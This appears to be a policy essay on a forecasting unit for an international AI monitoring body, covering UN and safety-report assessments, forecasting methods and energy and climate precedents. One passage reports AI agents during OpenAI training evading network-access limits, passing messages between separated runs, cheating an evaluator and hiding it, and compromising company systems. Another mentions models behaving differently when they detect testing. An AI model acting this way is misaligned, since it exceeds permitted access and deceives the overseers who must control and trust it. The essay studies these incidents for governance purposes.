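# A forecasting unit for an international AI monitoring body: purpose, design and precedents

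## What international AI monitoring looks like today

An international regime is a set of rules and procedures that states accept in one area of policy, usually by treaty, together with the organisations that run them. Under the nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, most states promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the regime's monitoring body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks their nuclear material. A monitoring body for AI would be an international organisation that collects information on AI development and checks whether states and companies keep agreed rules. There are several proposals for such a body, and some would also have it make forecasts.

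A forecasting unit would be a permanent staff that produces dated, checkable statements about future AI developments for the monitoring body and its member states. An example is "There is a 60% chance that an AI system will pass this named test by 31 December 2027", because anyone can check on that date whether it happened. "AI will soon run whole software projects" is too vague to check in this way. Comparing many such forecasts with what happened shows how far to trust the forecasters. As far as public sources show, no such unit exists for AI as of December 2026. There is also no international AI monitoring body in the full sense, only two scientific assessments with international backing and some partial arrangements.

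### What a monitoring body would measure

Rules must be based on something that outsiders can measure. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take just under twelve days. Training on that scale requires a lot of hardware and electricity at one or a few sites, so an inspector has some chance of finding it.

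A threshold is a level at which a legal duty or limit begins to apply. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this level carries systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Some draft treaties would go further and cap training compute. All such thresholds are weak in that they measure an input. Developers learn to get more out of the same compute, so a model trained with a given number of FLOP in three years may be more capable than one trained with the same number now.

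A threshold can instead be based on measured capability. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks time horizons for software work. The horizon of leading systems doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months from October 2024, according to data that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, adapted for its first report.

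At the slower of those two rates, a one-hour horizon grows to about three and a half hours in a year and twelve in two years. At the faster one, it grows to six hours in a year and thirty-seven in two. Officials who write a capability threshold meant to last two years are therefore assuming a growth rate, even if they don't intend to.

The Panel reported that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves, but there is no standard test for those thresholds and no outside check on them.

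### The UN Panel

The Panel is the nearest thing to a global observer of AI. The UN General Assembly founded it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. Its forty members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Secretary-General António Guterres said he had picked his list from more than 2,600 candidates, Inquirer reported, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

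The Assembly gave the Panel a narrow mandate to produce assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. These take the form of one annual report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with thematic briefs whenever the Panel thinks them necessary. The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI policy. The resolution does not give the Panel a right to enter a laboratory, demand documents or test a model, and it assigns no forecasting task. UN News (2026) describes the role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

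Two further clauses would make it harder to build a forecasting unit on the Panel. The Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain, so the Panel treats malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its remit to the extent that it touches military matters. A forecaster under the same restriction would have to leave out part of what governments most want to know. The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, so a unit that depended on the Panel might not exist in 2030 to score its forecasts about that year.

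The Panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Most of the report describes what AI systems can do now, who builds them, and whom they help and harm. It also includes a short list of possible future trajectories. In the short term, the Panel foresees larger models and early agents (AI systems that plan and use tools to pursue goals) working on real-world tasks. In the medium term, it foresees coordinated networks of agents and the integration of AI with robotics, and in the long term, self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology. The Panel did not define "short", "medium" and "long" in years or give a probability for any item, so the list cannot be scored for accuracy.

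Elsewhere the Panel came closer to a forecast, writing that if the trend in time horizons continues, agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". The sentence leaves open whether the Panel expects the trend to continue, and "soon" has no date. Some of this vagueness arises because the Assembly asked the Panel to document disagreement among researchers as well as consensus. For instance, the Panel did not choose among published forecasts of economic growth, which it noted diverge widely because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how much new work it creates.

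In September the Panel used its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to examine a single event as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. The Panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. The event took place from May to July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the brief, the agents got around limits on their network access, exchanged messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

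The brief discusses how the same mechanisms could lead to worse outcomes in more capable agents, but the Panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that the Panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The Panel made no recommendations, but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle comparable dangers.

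The Panel had no inspectors to send, so it relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. It published its account on 21 September, about two months after the events. That is fast for an international body, but a warning would have had to reach governments in the spring.

A second brief, on building countries' capacity to use and test AI, came out on 22 November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. A time horizon that doubles every 4.6 months grows more than fourfold in the ten months between the two reports, so urgent findings will have to go in the briefs.

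Some critics don't accept the Panel as a neutral observer. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to its "structural opacity". In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other, older assessment dates from November 2023, when governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a regular review of the science of general-purpose AI, covering what the systems can do, what risks they bring and how well safeguards work. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated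 one representative to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio chaired the report, and its independent experts, rather than the nominating governments, had full discretion over the content. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend particular policies.

The UN Panel and the Safety Report have complementary remits, but they overlap considerably in practice. The UN Panel answers to the General Assembly, which includes every member state, and covers languages, schools and farming as well as safety. The Safety Report has a narrower subject and fewer sponsors. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The UN Panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims, including the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for solid evidence about AI may get it too late to act on. Governments should therefore not treat a judgement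 that appears in both documents as two independent opinions.

### What is missing

Many smaller arrangements exist alongside the two assessments. The Panel lists the AI summits that followed Bletchley, technical standards bodies, a network of national AI safety institutes and the industry-run Frontier Model Forum, and judges each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Some arrangements gather data that a forecaster could use. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents.

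Developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts, in the Panel's account, mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. These arrangements do not amount to inspection. Some disclosures are legally required, but assurance still depends largely on developers' goodwill. A forecaster would therefore be extrapolating from figures that interested parties had selected, and could not easily tell whether progress had slowed or developers had decided to publish less.

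Neither body has a duty to state probabilities. The UN Panel is free to do so, since the Assembly forbade only prescription and a probability doesn't recommend any action. The phrase "existing research" in its mandate may be the greater obstacle. The Panel could clearly collect and compare forecasts that others have published. But if it asked its own members for probabilities and averaged them, it would be producing new findings, and a government that disliked the result could argue that the Panel had exceeded its mandate.

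There is also no public record from either body of past forecasts scored against outcomes. Governments can judge the authors by their credentials and arguments, both of which are strong, but not by how accurate their past forecasts were.

### The political opening

In May 2026 the idea of a stronger international body gained unlikely support from OpenAI, which backed a global AI governance organisation that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The organisation would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The reported functions do not include a right of inspection.

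Any such plan depends heavily on the United States. By the Panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15%, so a monitoring body without American cooperation would be unable to observe most of what it was set up to watch. The Trump administration has so far resisted UN involvement. Inquirer reported that it complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel, and that it refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. In September President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), dealt mainly with self-regulation.

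At a press conference on 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He repeated the call to the Security Council the next day, adding that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and pointed to the Panel as the source of evidence that all countries share (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

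Guterres's immediate request was only that states "begin discussions". A Secretary-General's appeal is not binding, and he leaves office at the end of December. The measures he wants, as listed by allAfrica, do not include forecasting. They are shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone.

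## Why a monitoring body might need forecasts

Guterres's list of measures does not include forecasting, but in 2023 two groups of researchers and a UN advisory body had each proposed that an international AI institution should forecast for governments. They asked for very different amounts of forecasting, and none of them described a staff that would publish probabilities and later check them against events.

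### How much forecasting the proposals asked for

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, made the most explicit request in July 2023. It proposed an observatory based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, but working far faster. The observatory would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of the most consequential AI systems, pool facts about spending and use, and offer governments model laws.

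Two of the plan's six activities involved forecasting. An annual report would carry "a rolling program of predictions and scenarios", mainly about technologies likely to come into use in the next two to three years. Working groups on subjects such as labour markets and education would also forecast effects, such as those of large language models on jobs and skills. In a shorter article, *The world needs a global AI observatory*, the same authors cut the plan to four activities but kept both kinds of forecasting. They did not say how predictions would differ from scenarios, ask for probabilities, or propose that anyone score the forecasts.

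The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) made regular assessment of AI's "future directions and implications" the first function of international governance. It proposed that experts report on the trajectory of AI "say every six months", and that companies give them access to information for horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. Horizon scanning identifies things worth watching, usually without estimating how likely they are. The report's summary table was more modest, listing a horizon-scanning report on risks that cross borders and a half-yearly review of AI policies rather than of AI itself.

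The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel but did not explicitly ask it to forecast. The panel would publish an annual report identifying scientific consensus on "technology trends", quarterly digests on how AI could serve development goals, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues such as new risks. A year later the General Assembly narrowed the task again, to analysing existing research.

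The advisers tried some horizon scanning themselves. In May 2024 they polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries about the next eighteen months. Of these, 74% expected AI development to accelerate and 89% expected adoption to accelerate. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms would become substantially more serious or widespread. Because the poll recorded levels of concern about loosely defined harms, nobody could say how accurate the experts had been about those harms when the eighteen months ended in November 2025.

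In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which would convene experts to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. Their motive was similar to that for a forecasting unit, because some dangers may need international action before they materialise, and states find it hard to prepare without an accepted account of where AI development is heading. But their proposal involved the least forecasting of those considered here. They described expert consensus only as a promising first step towards predicting trends, and set out no forecasting programme. They also doubted that the Commission could build a consensus, since future capabilities are hard to predict, there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and governments might politicise the work.

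Ho and colleagues assigned compliance monitoring to a different institution, an Advanced AI Governance Organization. The Global AI Observatory would have gathered facts without enforcing rules, and the UN AI Advisory Body did not recommend a monitoring agency. Attaching forecasters to a monitoring body therefore goes further than any of these proposals.

### The evidence problem

The main reason a monitoring body might need forecasts is the evidence dilemma that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described. Researchers need time to gather solid evidence, and AI keeps developing while governments wait for it.

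The Panel gave several reasons for the lag. Leading models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so researchers have to keep building harder ones. Some models have memorised published answers, and some may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Effects on society take even longer to measure. For instance, the Panel had American data showing a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but Danish data showing almost no effect.

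Suppose clear evidence of a dangerous ability appears six months after AI systems acquire it, and states then need eighteen months to agree on a rule. The rule would come two years after the ability. To have the rule ready when AI systems acquire the ability, states would have to start negotiating eighteen months earlier, before anyone could observe the ability. Any evidence they had then about when it would arrive would have to be a forecast.

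Acting late does the most harm when a mistake is hard to undo. For example, a developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, even if the model is later proved dangerous.

The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to create a monitoring agency. The UN AI Advisory Body concluded in 2024 that nobody had yet made the case for one, but that states might need it if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". In 2023 it had estimated that monitoring and verification would take 36 months to set up, so states that waited for the risks to become visible would not have inspectors until three years later.

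The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends better tests, tools for examining the inside of models, and continuous tracking of systems after release. These would all provide evidence about the present sooner, but someone would still have to work out what that evidence implies for next year.

### The argument in four premises

The proposals contain the parts of an argument that none of their authors states in full:

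1. International rules take a long time to agree.
2. AI changes materially in that time.
3. Some of the change is foreseeable.
4. A shared forecast serves states better than rival national ones.

So a body that monitors AI under international rules should also forecast.

### How slow the rules are

The creation of the UN Panel is a fair test of how quickly states can act, because they were only setting up a scientific body with no power over anyone. The UN's advisers began work in October 2023. Member states agreed to create the Panel in September 2024 and adopted its terms of reference eleven months later, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes as arduous. (The Global Observatory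 is a publication on international affairs, not the proposed AI observatory.) The Panel's first report came out in July 2026, 33 months after the advisers started.

Eighteen months is an optimistic figure for a new AI rule, because binding rules are likely to take longer. The UN AI Advisory Body allowed 24 to 36 months for negotiating new norms and 36 for enforcement. It also traces the regulation of chemical weapons, a more discouraging precedent, from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

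States can move faster in an emergency, and not every arrangement needs a treaty. Ho and colleagues suggest expedited procedures for setting standards, and letting a small group of leading AI states deal with urgent risks first. But states have to prepare in advance to act this quickly. The UN AI Advisory Body put an emergency response capacity, including "off-switches", among the functions that would take 36 months to build. Starting with a small group may also make other countries harder to enlist later. The premise that states act slowly is strongest for new agreements and new powers of inspection. States may be able to change a threshold in weeks if they have already agreed on how to do it.

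### How much AI changes in the meantime

Time horizons for certain software tasks double every four to seven months, according to one study that the Panel cites. Over an eighteen-month rule-making cycle, they would grow by a factor of about 6 if they doubled every seven months (2^(18/7)), or about 23 if they doubled every four (2^(18/4)).

Officials might begin drafting a rule when AI systems can complete a programming task that takes a person one working day. If they finish eighteen months later, the systems would by then be completing tasks that take a person six working days if growth follows the slower rate, or 23 if it follows the faster one. Over the 36 months that the UN's advisers allowed for enforcement, task length would grow about 35-fold or 512-fold. The uncertainty would also grow, with the fast estimate nearly four times the slow one after eighteen months and more than fourteen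 times after 36.

These figures assume that the rate holds, which it may not. They also concern the length of software tasks, although Reuters's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported a doubling of "task complexity". Longer tasks are not always more complex, and a rule on biological weapons could not rest on a trend in programming.

Other evidence of rapid change doesn't depend on task length. The Panel reports that the best score on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced AI models.

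Dangerous abilities also become cheaper to reproduce. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed $100 million of computing at the start of eighteen months of negotiations would need about $18 million by the end. More companies could then afford to train such a model, so a rule that officials designed for three companies might have to cover a dozen.

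One could still argue that the body needs only frequent, accurate measurements of the present. States could write rules that adjust to what inspectors find. For example, they might regulate the ten most capable models at any time, so nobody would have to predict how capable those models will be. This would avoid many forecasting errors, and it may be the better design where a body can act within weeks of a measurement.

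A top-ten rule works less well when the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on its rank. Ho and colleagues observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The rule would therefore stop covering last year's models just as many more people got access to them. A monitoring body also can't determine from present measurements how many inspectors to train, or which tests to commission, for the systems that will exist in two years.

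### How much of the change is foreseeable

Some of the change has been regular enough to extrapolate. METR's time horizons grew at a fairly steady exponential rate until October 2024, when growth sped up. A forecaster who had extended the old trend would have expected roughly sevenfold growth over the following eighteen months, whereas the new rate gives fifteenfold. That forecast would have been much too low, but an official who assumed no growth would have been even further off. Experts have also underestimated progress. The Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many had predicted.

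The effects of AI on society are harder to foresee than its capabilities. The ten-year economic forecasts that the Panel collected range from a productivity gain of under 1% to a GDP gain of 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. In a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb AI. A forecasting unit would therefore have a better chance of predicting AI capabilities than their effects on employment.

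A more basic worry is that the most important developments will be surprises. The UN AI Advisory Body saw a "high probability" of technical breakthroughs that would transform the field, and wanted a UN office ready to respond to unforeseen developments. In its poll, a majority of the experts worried about twelve of fourteen areas of risk. The two exceptions were unintended autonomous actions by AI systems and unintended interactions among several systems. Two years later OpenAI's agents did both, in the events that the Panel examined in its first thematic brief. The events fell outside the eighteen months the poll covered, so they don't prove the experts wrong. But a government that had used the poll to set its priorities would have put these two risks last.

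Surprises limit what forecasters can promise, but forecasting is still useful. A unit can give a wide range instead of a single figure, and it can estimate the probability of a breakthrough even if it can't describe the details. Officials who reject its forecast still have to assume something about the future when they write a rule, and they often assume that little will change.

Secrecy also causes some surprises. Developers gave only selected partners access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws. Governments outside that group could not see some advances that had already been made. The access to company information that the UN AI Advisory Body proposed would have revealed some of them.

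### Why states might share a forecast

The UN AI Advisory Body argued that pooling knowledge is most efficient at the global level, because states can pay once for something they all use. It added that a lack of scientific exchange can cause misperceptions and undermine trust between countries. For example, if two rival powers each overestimate the other's progress, both have a reason to hurry. Most countries have no national forecast that a shared one would replace. The Panel found that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without a shared forecast, they would have to rely on the claims of AI companies or of a more powerful government.

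By contrast, the states with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, have their own analysts and secret information that they will not share with an international staff. Each may also suspect that the other has influenced a joint forecast. Ho and colleagues recommend a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers, but warn that a body with broad political representation may find it harder to reach meaningful agreement. Experts on advanced AI also lack the kind of established discipline that climate scientists had to protect them from political pressure.

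A partial answer is for the body to share its inputs and let states draw their own conclusions. The Global Observatory distinguishes UN risk assessments by who collects the data and who analyses it. The IPCC produces a single global assessment centrally. For epidemics, national authorities assess their own risks and report to the World Health Organization. This gives them more ownership of the assessments, but the reports vary in quality. In a third arrangement, the UN gathers the data and national analysts interpret it.

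A forecasting unit could combine these by publishing common data and precisely worded questions, giving its own probabilities, and inviting governments to submit theirs. The US and Chinese governments could then learn where their own analysts disagreed with the unit, even if they did not trust its answer. This claim is weaker than the fourth premise because it treats national forecasts as useful additions, but it is easier to defend.

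### When an official forecast does harm

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the forecast is good enough to use. A bad official forecast could be worse than none, because many governments would make the same mistake at once. If the unit assumed a doubling time of seven months and the true figure was four, every state that relied on it would prepare for sixfold growth in eighteen months but face 23-fold growth. If governments had made their own forecasts, some would probably have been closer. If the unit overestimated growth instead, states could restrict useful systems for no reason and become less willing to believe the next warning.

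Publishing a range, along with any dissenting views, would reduce this danger. A public record of past forecasts and their results would also reduce it by showing governments how much weight to give the next forecast. None of the three proposals included such a record. The UN AI Advisory Body estimated that horizon scanning would take six to twelve months to set up, and monitoring and verification 36 months. If a forecasting unit could start as quickly as horizon scanning, it would have at least two years to build this record, by making short-range forecasts and publishing its errors, before inspectors began work and any rule depended on its judgement.

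## Forecasts, projections, scenarios and warnings

Mulgan and colleagues did not specify how their observatory's predictions would differ from its scenarios. A forecasting unit would have to distinguish its products more strictly, because only some of them would help build a record of accuracy. It could issue forecasts, projections, scenarios and warnings, which differ in what they assert and what they are useful for.

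| Product | What it asserts | Whether events can refute it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A defined event has a stated probability by a given date, or a quantity has a likely range | Yes, once there are many to check | How much to prepare, and how soon |
| Projection | A result follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will | Only if the assumptions held | Which assumption or policy makes the most difference |
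| Scenario | One possible future is coherent, usually with no probability | Almost never | Whether a plan would still work in that future |
| Early warning | A specified danger has become likely enough, or near enough, to call for action | Partly, since action may prevent the danger | Whether to act now |

A single probability forecast is hard to refute. If the unit gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the unit may still have been right, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Over a hundred such forecasts, about seventy of the events should happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, so a lower score is better. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

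In a 2022 tournament, for example, AI experts gave a 21.4% chance to the result that AI models later achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in such contests, gave it 9.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* If the outcome counts as 1, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.62 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, where lower is better and an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups did badly, and anyone can calculate by how much, which would be impossible for a scenario.

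### One question in four forms

Governments might ask the unit whether AI systems will be doing most AI research by the end of 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, treats a very similar event as a signal. It advises planners to revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

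As a forecast, the unit's answer might be: "There is a 30% chance that AI systems will be doing most of the research at one or more leading AI developers by 31 December 2028." (The 30% is only an illustration.)

A projection starts from assumptions. In February 2026 the best AI systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, according to METR figures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British government report. One possible assumption is that AI systems will do most AI research once they can complete projects that take a researcher six months, or about 1,000 working hours. Task length would then have to grow about 83-fold, or 6.4 doublings. If it doubles every 4.6 months, the recent rate in the UN Panel's data, AI systems would reach that point in July 2028. If it doubles every 6.6 months, the earlier rate, they would reach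 it in August 2029. An official can see from the calculation that the date depends on the growth rate, but not which rate will hold or whether success on software tasks carries over to research.

A scenario would describe the world in which the event has happened. For example, it might be set in late 2028, when three developers leave most of their research to AI agents. Human staff set the goals and approve the largest experiments, but no longer read most of the code. New models appear every few weeks, and two of the companies refuse to let inspectors test them before release because a delay would give a rival the lead. A monitoring body whose inspectors need two months per model would discover that its plan fails in this future, even if it did not consider that future likely.

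An early warning might read: "AI systems did 40% of the research at two leading developers last quarter, up from 20% six months earlier. The share will probably pass half within a year, before inspectors can test models that AI systems largely designed. Member states should open emergency talks now."

Unlike the forecast, the warning includes a judgement about how much risk is too much. According to the OECD (2025), some experts at a meeting in November 2024 made a similar distinction about AI thresholds. They thought researchers could assess the level of risk from evidence, but that how much risk society should tolerate was a question of values. By that reasoning, member states would decide in advance what level of risk deserves a warning, and the unit would judge whether the risk had reached that level.

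### Writing the resolution criteria

The forecast above is still too vague to score, because "most", "doing" and "AI research" could each mean several things. Differences in wording can move answers by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

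The unit would therefore attach resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. They might read as follows:

1. The event happens if AI systems do more than half of the AI research at one or more covered developers in any calendar quarter that ends between the date of the forecast and 31 December 2028.
2. The covered developers are the five companies that completed the largest training runs of 2027, measured in FLOP, according to the monitoring body's register.
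3. AI research means choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing the code for them and interpreting the results. It excludes work on products, sales and administration.
4. An AI system does a task if people spend less than a tenth of the time on it, including instructions and checking, that a skilled researcher would have needed to do it alone.
5. Assessors draw a random sample of 200 research tasks from each developer's records for the quarter, and weight each task by the time a skilled researcher would have needed. The sample result is final, however close to half it is.
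6. Three assessors with no financial ties to AI developers decide disputed cases by majority vote, and publish the result by 30 June 2029.
7. If no sample exceeds half and fewer than three developers have opened their records, the unit cancels the question and publishes the reason. In all other cases without a sample above half, the answer is no.

The weighting can change the result. If AI systems do 90 tasks of one hour each and people do 10 tasks of forty hours each, AI systems do 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the work. The criteria also have to make the sample's figure final, because a sample of 200 tasks can easily give a figure seven percentage points from the true share, and unequal weights widen the error.

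Defining research also prevents forecasters from confusing automated coding with automated research. In two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, AI systems write nearly all code by 2030 but still do not fully automate AI research. A question about writing code would get a different answer from one about choosing and interpreting experiments.

The unit could not answer this question from public sources. As Sarma and colleagues point out, developers are best placed to track how much of their research AI systems do. Outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. The rule on missing records prevents a refusal from counting as a "no". Otherwise, developers could make the unit's forecasts look too high by refusing access.

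### Energy projections that readers took for forecasts

AI scenario writers have borrowed from energy and climate research. The think tank CFG, for example, drew on Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways that the IPCC uses. Both fields have also had long public arguments about what claims such documents contain.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly rich energy-importing countries, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its analysts make assumptions about population, economic growth, technology costs and government policy. A computer model then calculates, for each sector, how much energy people will use, which power plants and machines will supply it, and what they will emit. The scenarios differ mainly in the policies assumed. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law or regulation. The Stated Policies Scenario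 adds measures that governments have proposed, to the extent that the analysts think each is likely to be implemented. For the Net Zero Emissions scenario, the analysts work backwards from an energy system with net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 to calculate what would have to happen first. The two policy scenarios are projections, despite their names, because they show what follows from stated assumptions.

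During the 2010s, successive editions of the *Outlook* showed yearly solar installations staying near their then-current level for decades. Installations instead rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to around 100 in 2018 and over 400 in 2023. A famous chart by Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, shows the real figures climbing steeply while each year's IEA line branches off and runs flat. Critics concluded that the agency could not forecast.

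The agency replied that it had calculated what would follow from existing and planned policies, not made a forecast, and that governments had since adopted stronger policies. This defence is partly fair, because a calculation based on one set of policies isn't tested when governments adopt another. But solar panels also became cheaper much faster than the analysts had assumed, and a cost assumption can be badly wrong in its own right. Rerunning an old version of the model with the policies governments actually adopted could separate the two explanations. If it still showed too little solar power, the fault would lie in the model or its cost assumptions.

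Readers understandably mistook the agency's central projection for a forecast, because they wanted to know how much solar power to expect in 2030 and the agency's renewable energy forecasts look only about five years ahead. Readers would probably make the same mistake if a forecasting unit published a projection of time horizons to 2030 without saying how likely it was.

The lack of probabilities also made the scenarios easier to use for political ends. In 2025, after the Trump administration had accused it of understating future demand for oil and gas, the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which it had dropped five years earlier. Oil demand keeps growing to 2050 in that scenario but peaks around 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario. People on either side of the debate over future oil demand could cite an official IEA figure, and the agency had not said which scenario was more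 likely.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published forty scenarios of future emissions, which depend on population, wealth, technology and policy. On principle, it did not say whether any scenario was more likely than another. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers cannot judge a danger without some idea of its probability, and that if experts did not estimate it, users would make their own, less informed guesses. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated observations, and there is only one future society to observe. Emissions also depend on choices the scenarios were meant to inform.

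The IPCC gives probabilities for how the climate responds to a given path of emissions, but not for the paths themselves. In its 2021 report, warming by the end of the century is very likely to be between 3.3 and 5.7 °C on the highest path and between 2.1 and 3.5 °C on an intermediate one. To work out the overall chance of passing 4 °C, a reader has to assign a probability to each path, multiply it by the chance of passing 4 °C on that path, and add up the results. The answer depends almost entirely on the probabilities the reader assigns. For example, if the chance is 60% on a high path and 1% on a moderate one, a reader who thinks the two paths equally likely gets about 30%, and one who gives the high path a 5% chance gets about 4%.

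The dispute over RCP8.5 arose from this gap. The pathway is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. Climate modellers chose it from the upper end of the published range, partly because a strong signal is easier to study. Many later papers called it "business as usual", which readers took to mean the future to expect if governments did nothing more. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, since the pathway generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues countered that cumulative emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century.

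The two papers are partly compatible, because a pathway can match the past fifteen years and still be a poor guide to the next eighty. But they disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was, twenty years after the IPCC had declined to say how likely its emissions scenarios were. In 2021, after thousands of studies had used the pathway, the IPCC noted that the likelihood of such high emissions was low, given recent changes in the energy sector.

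### How the OECD moved from probabilities to scenarios

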